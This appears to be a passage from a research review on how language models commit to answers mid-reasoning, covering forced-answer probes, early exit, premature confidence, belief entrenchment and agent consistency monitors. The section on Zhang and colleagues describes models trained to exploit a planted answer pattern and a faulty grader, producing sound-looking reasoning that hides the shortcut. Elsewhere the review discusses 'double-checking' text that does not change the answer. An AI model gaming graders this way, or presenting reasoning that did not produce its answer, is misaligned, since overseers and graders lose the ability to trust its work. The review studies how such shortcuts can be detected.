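In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), on logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and on GPQA-Diamond. Their "commitment boundary" is the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours. In the water example, that rise comes between 60% and 70%, where confidence goes from 0.72 to 0.91.

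In more than 3,000 solutions by gpt-oss-20b to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence accounted for most of the increase in many solutions. The point where the model settled often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4, but after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

Much of the reasoning before the boundary was a real search for the answer. In many of the MATH-500 solutions, gpt-oss-20b first became fairly confident in a different answer and then dropped it. Those solutions averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the ones that went straight to the final answer.

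Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, but both results can be true because Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found that models settle earliest.

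### Why hindsight does not make a stopping rule

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* gives a precise definition of the commitment point and tests what happens when someone tries to detect it live, before the reasoning is complete. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. It had to fill in a five-line template with the sums, then the word "even" or "odd", and finally a verdict of yes or no. Before each token of the response, the researchers calculated the probability of the phrases that would express each verdict, and took the difference of their logarithms:

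δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 0 means that the two verdicts are equally likely, and a δ of 2 means that yes has about 88% of their combined probability. The model has committed at the earliest token before the verdict at which:

- it favours the verdict that it eventually gives;
- δ is at least 2 in either direction;
- the favoured verdict does not change again.

The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the verdict. It averaged 17 to 31 tokens across four versions of the task, and the verdict appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens. In a rerun that controlled the output more tightly, the average lead was 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. A human reader would know the verdict as soon as the model wrote "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, so a lead of three or four tokens may be little more than the gap between two lines of the template.

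Two of the three conditions depend on what the model does later, so a rule that has to work while the model is still running can't use them. The researchers tried an obvious substitute: stopping as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and the latest readings (up to three) pointed to the same verdict. In the three versions about even sums, this did no better than chance, with the verdict at the stopping point matching the eventual one only 51% to 52% of the time.

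The rule failed because it stopped almost immediately. In the basic version, it stopped about 43 tokens before the verdict, which appeared after 43 tokens on average. The model strongly favoured one verdict before adding anything, then changed its favoured verdict about four times. On questions about which of two sums was larger, the same rule was right 95% of the time, perhaps because the answer can be guessed from the numbers before adding them.

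The stricter rerun produced better rules. The researchers fitted each rule on some responses and tested it on others, where it predicted the eventual verdict 89.5% to 100% of the time. The rules worked largely because they ignored every reading until the model was between 35% and 75% of the way through. That point is easy to locate in a five-line template but hard to locate in an agent's run, which might end after five steps or fifty. The tests were also small, with 19 to 29 responses for each version.

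### Forced answers from an agent

Okcu and colleagues applied forced answering to a gpt-oss-20b agent that fetched a key and unlocked a door in a text grid. For each of 1,276 decisions from 95 runs, they forced the model to choose among four moves at up to 80 points in its reasoning. The preferred move changed an average of six times before the commitment point, which came a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

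For 753 of the decisions, the researchers could also identify the sentence in which the model stated its choice. In all but one of these, the preferred move had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Their definition may lengthen this lead, because a sentence counted as the stated choice only if no later sentence named a different move. A model that announced its choice and then mentioned an alternative while checking would be counted as stating its choice later.

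At checkpoints before the model first mentioned any candidate move, the probability of its eventual move rose much as it did overall, from 0.35 early in the reasoning to 0.92 near the end. This suggests that the preference was not just a repetition of a move the model had already named. However, only 37% of decisions settled before the first mention of a candidate move.

Okcu and colleagues describe this settling as gradual, while Scalena and colleagues found a sharp transition in the same model. The rising average fits either description, because a sharp jump at a different place in each decision would also produce a smooth average. The six changes of preference are better evidence that decisions in the grid were not determined by a single sentence. The task probably matters too, because a calculation can produce its result in one line, whereas a model comparing four moves can switch between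 them repeatedly.

Even when the model, forced to answer, gave its eventual move more than 90% confidence, its preferred move still changed at least once later in 8.9% of cases.

### Is the later reasoning idle?

Once a researcher can read the answer partway through a model's reasoning, the rest of the reasoning may seem to do nothing. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after this boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it doesn't affect the answer, even where the model writes that it is double-checking. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

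The design of this comparison favours the researchers' conclusion. When they changed the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to rely on, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they removed all the later reasoning, so the model had no chance to notice and repair the errors. Changing half of the later numbers also altered 28% of the answers, so that text had some influence.

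The usual definition of a commitment point also guarantees part of the result, that no later check changed the answer. If one had, the commitment point would have come after it. A check that changes nothing could still have caught a mistake, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total. Scalena and colleagues define their boundary by the largest rise in confidence, which doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same, though they report that confidence generally stayed high afterward.

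In one *Reasoning Theater* example, DeepSeek-R1 corrected a mistake late in its reasoning. It had to predict what a line of code would print in Python 3 but reasoned about Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

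Forcing an answer may also create the preference it is meant to measure. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their added phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate. In the grid, gpt-oss-20b already favoured one direction before it began to reason. When it ended up moving right, the answer forced at the start already gave that move 66%, compared with 14% for up and down when it ended up choosing those moves. Decisions to move right also had the earliest median commitment point, at 0.39 of the way through the reasoning, compared with 0.61 for moves down. Some of the early settling may therefore be a default that happened to match the final choice.

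The wording of the possible answers also matters. In the stricter rerun of the yes-or-no task, scoring only the labels gave the same favourite as scoring the full final line in 89% to 100% of readings, depending on the version.

Further experiments by Okcu and colleagues show that written reasoning can still redirect a choice. They took the prompt from one decision, added part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move, and forced the model to answer. On average, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original move for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17, even though the prompt showed the actual grid. This held whether they added the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

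In another test, the researchers added one sentence saying that the model should double-check and that its second choice was the correct move, then immediately forced an answer. When the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, the forced answer switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6%. The test shows that a settled preference can change, but not how often the change would have lasted if the reasoning had continued, because the model had no chance to examine the suggestion and reject it.

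Editing the hidden states had much less effect. The researchers chose hidden states that predicted how decided the model was, then pushed them in a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a push in a random direction. When they replaced all of the hidden states for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision, the model made the intended move in 20.8% of cases. A probe can thus find information about a decision in hidden states even when editing them barely affects the decision, and its success does not show that the model has stopped using the text.

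These experiments also provide little insight into agents that neglect to look for evidence, because they tested only how models use information they already have. The grid agent saw the whole grid at every step, and Scalena and colleagues did not test models that use tools.

### Stopping early to save computation

If a model has settled on its answer, further reasoning may use time and money for no benefit. Early exit means stopping the reasoning at that point and taking the answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe's confidence reached a threshold. A 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, which means that a model with 90 correct answers out of 100 would lose about three of them. An 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings,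 of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize whether a model had no firm answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. They report savings of up to 55% of the reasoning, though they give the maximum as 35% in the paper's conclusion. The 55% figure is the median saving for Gemma 4 on MATH-500, where the probe fired before the model had settled in 16% of cases and failed to detect that it had settled in 25%. Qwen3-14B also reached 55% on another test.

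How much accuracy the method loses depends on how soon it stops. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first sign of a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signs in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the logic puzzles, using a probe trained on the mathematics problems reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

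Other methods prompt the model to rate whether its reasoning is sufficient. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this when the model produces a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often follows an answer. They give the model the question and its reasoning so far, and prompt it for a score from 0 to 100. With the threshold set at 100, responses from three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were 28.9% to 34.9% shorter on average, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

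Xiang and colleagues chose this approach because models can be very confident in wrong answers. They compared it with DEER, which forces an answer at similar words and stops when the model is confident in it. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 81.9% without early exit, 81.0% with their method and 79.3% with DEER. Forced answers are hard to use when the output is long or open-ended, such as a research report, because there is no short answer to compare between checkpoints.

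Fewer tokens do not always mean a faster response. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, DEER cut the average length from about 4,500 tokens to 2,600 but increased the time per response from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. Xiang and colleagues' method reduced the time to 1.9 seconds.

Deciding whether a model needs to reason is harder before it has started. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, adapted six early-exit methods to decide at the outset whether a model should reason or answer directly. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond with full reasoning and 19.2% with none. When the decision was based on the model's rating of its own confidence, accuracy was 29.3%. Another method, DEER, kept accuracy at 47.0%, but mainly because it skipped reasoning on only 4% of the questions, which saved about 2% of the tokens.

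Early exit also removes any chance that the model will later correct a wrong answer it settled on too soon. Scalena and colleagues warn that even a small share of answers cut off too early may be unacceptable in medicine or law.

Stopping early could do even more harm with an agent. Ending the reasoning within one step saves text, but ending the whole run would also cancel any searches the agent had yet to make. In the original water company example, the agent gave the pipe works a probability of 0.7 after two steps, and a rule that ended the run there would have kept the agent from opening the map.

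## Does early settling go with worse reasoning?

If settling early often means settling too soon, responses in which the model settles early should contain more bad reasoning. On some benchmarks they clearly do, but on others the difference is small, and none of the studies shows that settling early caused the bad reasoning.

### Counting the flaws

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested two open-weight 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions came from four benchmarks: CSQA (everyday common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (logic problems from the American law school admission test) and MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries, that require combining clues). The researchers made the model answer at eleven evenly spaced points in each response,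 several times at each point, and recorded how often these answers matched its final answer.

They then classified the responses by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the confidence values follows the order of the checkpoints. It is +1 if confidence rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if it shows no trend. Responses below 0.4 counted as prematurely confident, and the rest as gradually confident.

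OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini looked for flaws by splitting each response into single statements and checking each one against the question and the earlier statements. It flagged statements that misread the question, ignored strong evidence for another answer, lacked support, contradicted an earlier statement or drew the wrong conclusion.

| Benchmark | Flaws per response, early confidence | Flaws per response, gradual confidence | Responses with any flaw, early | Responses with any flaw, gradual |
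|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Prematurely confident responses had 2.8 times as many flaws as gradually confident ones on CSQA and 1.3 times as many on LSAT, but only about 1.1 times as many on GPQA and MuSR. The difference also depended on the threshold. On CSQA, it was 0.30 flaws per response at a threshold of 0.4 and only 0.05 at 0.8. On MuSR, the gradually confident responses had more flaws at some thresholds in between.

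Wrong answers usually come with flawed reasoning, so the link might exist simply because prematurely confident responses are wrong more often. Gai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers, at nine thresholds. On CSQA, the gap was widest at a threshold of 0.5, where o3-mini found a flaw in 12.5% of the prematurely confident responses and 3.7% of the others. The figures were 10.0% and 4.8% at 0.4, and 5.8% and 4.8% at 0.8. Prematurely confident responses were flawed more often at all nine thresholds on both CSQA and GPQA, so wrong answers don't fully explain the link.

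The count of flawed responses also depends on which model checks them. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini, it found flaws in 30.0% of the prematurely confident CSQA responses and 20.4% of the others, a gap of about 10 percentage points instead of the 24 found with o3-mini. On the other three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 flagged nearly every response, so the two groups no longer differed much in their share of flawed responses.

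### Answers that contradict the reasoning

The most common flaw was a wrong conclusion. One CSQA question asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder does not prevent someone from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail". The model could contradict itself in this way if it had fixed its answer in advance, because the reasoning would have no effect on the choice.

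Gai and colleagues also give the confidence trajectory for another question, about which ideas James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. At every checkpoint, at least 92% of the forced answers matched the final answer, "manual". The researchers consider the response contradictory because it had described another option, "control model", as one James would probably favour. But the question is about what James would dislike, so rejecting an option he favours is consistent. The example is therefore stronger evidence of early confidence than of bad reasoning.

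The wrong-conclusion category is also broader than its name suggests. Gai and colleagues define a wrong conclusion as a final answer that contradicts the reasoning, yet they report an average of 2.43 per response on LSAT. A response has only one final answer, so o3-mini must also have counted faulty intermediate conclusions. Ignored evidence, the flaw closest to premature commitment, was 4.5 times as common in prematurely confident LSAT responses as in the others.

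*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a related pattern using a different method. It estimates the strength of a model's initial belief from how the model's probabilities are spread over the possible answers before any reasoning. On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, tended to overlook its own written reasoning when the initial belief was strong. This is also a correlation, but it doesn't depend on another model to judge the argument's quality.

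### What a flat trajectory can mean

A model that can answer a question without working through it is confident from the start. Its written reasoning may skip steps it doesn't need, and a checker could flag that reasoning as unsupported. The response would count as prematurely confident and flawed, even though settling early was justified. Ambiguity in some questions may also affect both how confidence changes during the response and how many flaws it contains. A better test would compare responses to the same question that settle early with ones that settle gradually.

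Rank correlation can also misclassify responses because it ignores how high the confidence is. A response whose confidence rises steadily from 0.95 to 0.99 has a correlation of +1 and counts as gradual. Gai and colleagues checked their groups with a second measure that accounts for the size of the changes. At the default threshold, with a cut-off fitted to each benchmark, the two measures gave the same classification for at least 87% of responses on every benchmark.

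The wording used to force an answer can also affect which answer the model gives, especially early in its reasoning. A model that had really settled on an answer should give the same one whatever the wording. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested two models on three benchmarks, using two wordings to force answers. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third.

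Gai and colleagues also counted flaws in responses to 100 arithmetic problems, in which Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. At a threshold of 0.5, 37.3% of the prematurely confident responses had a flaw, compared with 11.8% of the gradual ones, but the latter figure is only two of 17 responses. In this experiment, the researchers measured agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own. A response that never gets near the correct answer has a flat, low trajectory, so it is classed as prematurely confident, and its wrong result counts as a flaw. Part of the association therefore follows from the definitions. Among correct responses, 13.3% of the prematurely confident ones had a flaw, compared with 6.2% of the gradual ones, which is apparently a single response.

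Even if early settling harms reasoning, it may not account for most errors. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, had answered incorrectly. In 33.8% of these errors, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions, the model already favoured the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and continued to favour it to the end. In the rest, it settled on the wrong option later.

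### When the answer comes from a shortcut

Early confidence is more suspicious when a model could not have solved the problem so quickly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied such cases by giving models a way to get the answer without solving the problem. They used hard mathematics problems and questions about computer code, and set up three kinds of shortcut:

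- **An explicit hint.** The prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular value, which was the correct one.
- **A hidden pattern.** In the mathematics problems, the question's number was also its answer, and reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit this.
- **A faulty grader.** During training, the mathematics grader accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one, and the code grader accepted any answer containing a "2".

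For the hints and hidden patterns, a response counted as shortcut reasoning if the model answered correctly with the clue and incorrectly without it. For the faulty grader, a response counted if it passed that grader but failed a sound one. The label therefore depends on how removing the shortcut changes the result, rather than on a judge's opinion of the argument.

The detection method forces an answer after each step of reasoning, but it does not compare that answer with a reference. It looks at how concentrated the model's probabilities are over the next token, using negative entropy:

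C = Σ p log p

If four tokens are equally likely, C is about −1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, C is about −0.17. A value closer to 0 means the model is more committed to one answer, whatever that answer is. Zhang and colleagues compute the area under the curve of C over the whole response, so early commitment produces a higher total.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, given as a range across the three models. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

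| Task | Explicit hint | Hidden pattern | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.78–0.83 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Code | 0.64–0.71 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |

The method worked well on mathematics and less well on code, where answers are longer and the probabilities for one token are less informative about the whole answer. TRACE, an earlier method that samples several answers at each point, detected the hidden pattern in mathematics slightly better but took roughly 11 to 18 times as long.

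GPT-4o, which read the responses without access to the models' probabilities, detected shortcuts less reliably. Its F1 score on mathematics was 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the new method. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method catches most shortcuts and raises few false alarms. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because its published prompt included the response but not the question or hint. The result still suggests that counting flaws in the text, as o3-mini did, can miss reasoning that looks sound but did not produce the answer.

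Asking the models about their own confidence worked even less well. When given the explicit hint in mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was usually less likely to predict that its answer would pass if it had used the shortcut, and this measure scored 0.28. The model's early commitment showed in its forced answers but not in its stated confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two reward models, which score responses during training. The models often gave higher scores to polished shortcut responses, but did so less when the researchers added a warning to responses the detector had flagged.

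These results show that early confidence can reveal a shortcut researchers planted, but not that it reveals premature commitment in ordinary work. The models had 3 or 4 billion parameters, the tasks had answers that a program could check, and the researchers chose the detection threshold using labelled examples. With an explicit hint, the early answer was also correct and came from someone else, so a model that adopted it might have been relying on an expert.

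### Belief entrenchment

Confidence trajectories cannot show whether a model became surer because of good evidence or would have become surer whatever it found. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) approach this problem by looking across many questions for belief entrenchment, the tendency of beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean.

Their measure relies on the martingale property, a rule of rational belief under which a reasoner's expected future belief equals its current belief. If you expect, on average, to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today.

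The map in the water company example shows why. The agent begins with a belief of 0.7 that the pipe works are to blame. Suppose that most complaints come from the south with a probability of 0.2 if the pipe works are to blame, and 0.8 if the treatment plant is. The agent then has a 0.38 chance of finding a southern pattern, which would lower its belief to 0.37, and a 0.62 chance of finding something else, which would raise it to 0.90. The average is

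0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.70

The map will change the agent's belief, but the agent cannot predict the direction of the change from its current belief alone.

The Martingale Score measures departures from this rule. For each question i, let bᵢ be the starting belief and Δbᵢ the change in belief. The score M is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change from the starting belief:

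M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(bᵢ − mean of b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean of b)²

A rational reasoner should have a slope of about 0. A positive slope means that higher starting beliefs go with larger increases. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 doesn't change on average. A belief of 0.8 is 0.3 above the midpoint, so it rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to 0.83. A belief of 0.2 falls to 0.17, so both beliefs move further from 0.5.

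A positive score is clear evidence of entrenchment only when the point of no change lies near 0.5. If the slope is 0.1 but the point of no change is 0, a belief of 0.8 rises to 0.88 and a belief of 0.2 rises to 0.22. The second belief has moved against its original leaning, even though the score is the same.

### How widespread is it?

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper from its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

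With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt, and significantly positive in 48. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. The researchers report an average of 0.086 for paper decisions, but that figure matches their individual scores only if the three negative ones are counted as positive. With the signs kept, the average is 0.057.

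These slopes are small, but they apply to a single step of reasoning. At 0.037 per step around a midpoint of 0.5, a belief of 0.8 would rise to about 0.81 after one step and 0.93 after ten, if the slope stayed the same. Only DeepSeek R1 had a clearly lower tendency than the other models. When two copies of a model debated each forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

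The researchers also varied the system prompt. One version told the model to consider that it might be wrong and to be cautious about reinforcing its beliefs. Another told it to present only arguments for its existing belief. The average scores were nearly equal:

| Prompt | Average Martingale Score |
|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 0.072 |
| No system prompt | 0.075 |
| Prior-conforming (argue only for the existing belief) | 0.082 |

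The margins of error, between 0.014 and 0.018, are larger than the differences. Averaging the published scores across all settings with their signs kept gives 0.066, 0.070 and 0.064, so the prompt that demanded one-sided arguments has the lowest average. All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from that prompt, on paper decisions.

In forecasting, the individual chain-of-thought scores average 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt, a difference that the averages hide. Asking for critical thinking may therefore help with some tasks, but it did not reliably reduce entrenchment across the three domains.

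### Does entrenchment mean worse judgement?

A positive score could come from good reasoning. Suppose a model is too cautious at first, so that 83% of the events it gives a probability of 0.8 actually happen. Good reasoning should then raise those probabilities to 0.83 on average. The slope would be positive because the model was correcting its initial caution. If positive scores arise this way, higher scores should go with better forecasts.

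He and colleagues found the opposite in forecasting. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. With chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly worse.

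The researchers describe this link as causal, but their evidence is a set of regressions across combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method. Controlling for these factors makes some other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, a model that understands a topic poorly might both make bad forecasts and fail to think of counterarguments. The researchers did not find the link for conference decisions on papers, which they attribute to such decisions being an unreliable standard of truth.

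It is also unclear whose beliefs the study measured, because the prompt told GPT-4o to give its own assessment as an independent observer after reading each step. The scores may show how a one-sided argument persuades a reader, which could differ from the model's confidence when researchers force it to answer. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. This suggests that readers interpret the text similarly, but it does not show what the model would have answered.

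*DERELAB* (2026) provides independent evidence of the same tendency. It tests whether models revise a conclusion when new information, such as an exception to a rule, should overturn it. The bias towards earlier beliefs was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. But each model was tested on at least 9,000 updates, enough to detect even tiny effects. In one test, a statistically significant bias had an effect size of 0.008, which the paper calls negligible.

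He and colleagues studied only how models reason about information they already have, not how they respond to evidence fetched with tools. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the Martingale Score to a task closer to an agent's work, in which models choose batches of candidates to test over several rounds. It reports that the pattern of belief changes rules out entrenchment in the models' initial beliefs.

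That paper also corrects a bias in the original score caused by errors in measuring the starting belief. If an error makes the starting belief look too high, the change that follows will look too low, which pushes the slope down. Removing this bias would usually raise the scores of He and colleagues, so the correction probably does not explain the conflicting results. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, since a test result can contradict a model in a way that the model's own next paragraph seldom does.

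## Can repeated runs reveal that an agent has settled?

Researchers can use forced answers and probes to study a single run. They can also run the same agent on the same task several times and compare its hidden states across runs. If the hidden states become very similar partway through, the agent may have settled into one way of handling the task. Mehta and Datta found that runs with similar hidden states tend to behave alike. But much of the similarity seems to come from the agent reading the same documents in each run, and similar hidden states do not show whether the answer is right.

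### Agents that disagree with themselves

The experiment followed earlier work on how much an agent's behaviour changes from run to run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, running each model ten times on every question. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent could search the paragraphs, open one, or give its answer.

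In ten runs of the same question, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 4.2 different sequences of actions, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and GPT-5 2.4. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Yagubyan (2026) also found that runs tend to separate early, in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, carried out 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Across 1,140 runs, 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. The runs usually chose the same tools in the same order and varied more in what they entered, such as search terms.

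Consistent behaviour often goes with correct answers. On 100 of Mehta's questions, Llama was right 92% of the time when its runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 60% of the time when they followed six or more. Easy questions explain some of this gap, because they produce both correct answers and consistent runs. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained clear for Gemini 3 Pro, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

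An agent can also make the same mistake every time. Mehta separately examined the 36 questions that the four models together answered correctly less than 40% of the time. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on one of these questions, and in 52 of those cases most of its answers were marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". A high share of errors is unsurprising because Mehta chose these questions for their low accuracy, but the cases show that ten matching runs can all be wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) covers the confident errors that coding agents also make.

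### Measuring similarity and variability

Comparing actions shows whether runs behave alike, but not what is happening inside the model. *INSIDE* (2024) had already compared hidden states across several answers to one question, as a way to detect invented facts. Mehta and Datta applied a similar comparison to an agent's successive steps.

They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions, 50 easy and 50 hard, ten times each in the ReAct format. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each step and compared it across runs at the same step. For the main result they used step 4 and layer 40 of 80.

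Their measure, which they call representational commitment, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here n is the number of runs and hᵢ is the hidden state of run i, a list of numbers. The dot product hᵢ · hⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and ‖hᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in hᵢ. The cosine is 1 if two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten runs form 45 pairs.

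Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers instead of 8,192, and that three runs had the hidden states (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). Each has a length of 5, so the cosines are:

- runs 1 and 2: (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96
- runs 1 and 3: (15 + 0) / 25 = 0.60
- runs 2 and 3: (20 + 0) / 25 = 0.80

The average is about 0.79. If the third run's hidden state had also been (4, 3), the average would have been about 0.97. Real hidden states from the same question tend to be similar anyway. Ordinary runs in one experiment averaged 0.922 at step 4, so a value of 0.9 does not indicate unusual agreement.

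Mehta and Datta used the coefficient of variation (CV) of the number of steps, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much the runs differed in behaviour. Five runs with 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 steps have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so their CV is 0.13. Five runs with 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7 steps have the same mean but a CV of 0.36.

The CV is a crude measure because two runs of equal length can open different documents and reach opposite conclusions. Mehta and Datta therefore also compared the runs' sequences of actions, and found the same pattern as with the step counts. Different reasoning can still produce the same sequence of actions, so neither measure shows that two runs reached their answers in the same way.

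### Similar hidden states and steadier runs

At step 4, the correlation between similarity and CV was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16), so questions with more similar hidden states tended to have less variable runs. Similarity accounted for roughly 12% of the variance in CV between questions (the square of the correlation), but the wide interval leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain.

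Mehta and Datta repeated the analysis with two other open-weight models and with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that leave the necessary reasoning steps unstated.

| Model | Questions | Step | Layer | Correlation with CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | 40 | −0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | 64 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 4 | 16 | −0.36 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 5 | 16 | −0.58 |
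| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | 72 | −0.83 |

Except for the first row, these figures come from the layers or steps with the strongest results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on that choice. At step 4 on HotpotQA, the correlation was negative in all three models at every reported layer except layer 0, which represents the token before any further processing.

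It is less clear that the hidden states give an early warning. Runs on StrategyQA averaged 5.1 steps, so step 3 was more than halfway through. For HotpotQA, the paper reports an average of about 12 steps, but by step 5 only 65 of the 100 questions had at least two Llama runs with a usable hidden state. Many runs were therefore probably much shorter than average. If so, step 4 was often near the end, and there was little variation left to predict.

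### A monitor built from three partial runs

A warning that required ten complete runs would come too late to be useful, so Mehta and Datta built a monitor that predicts from the hidden states of three partial runs whether the full set of runs on a question will vary a lot or a little.

They scored the monitor by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen question with highly variable runs above a randomly chosen one with steady runs. Guessing would score 0.5. The monitor averaged 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.94.

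That figure appears to come from an easy version of the task, in which the monitor only had to separate the most variable fifth of the questions from the least variable fifth. With all ten runs, the best score on this version was 0.97. When the monitor had to sort every question into the more variable or less variable half, the best score for Llama was 0.85, from a feature based on principal component analysis, which summarizes the hidden states with fewer numbers. Similarity at layer 40 alone scored 0.55 for Llama, barely better than guessing, and 0.86 for Qwen.

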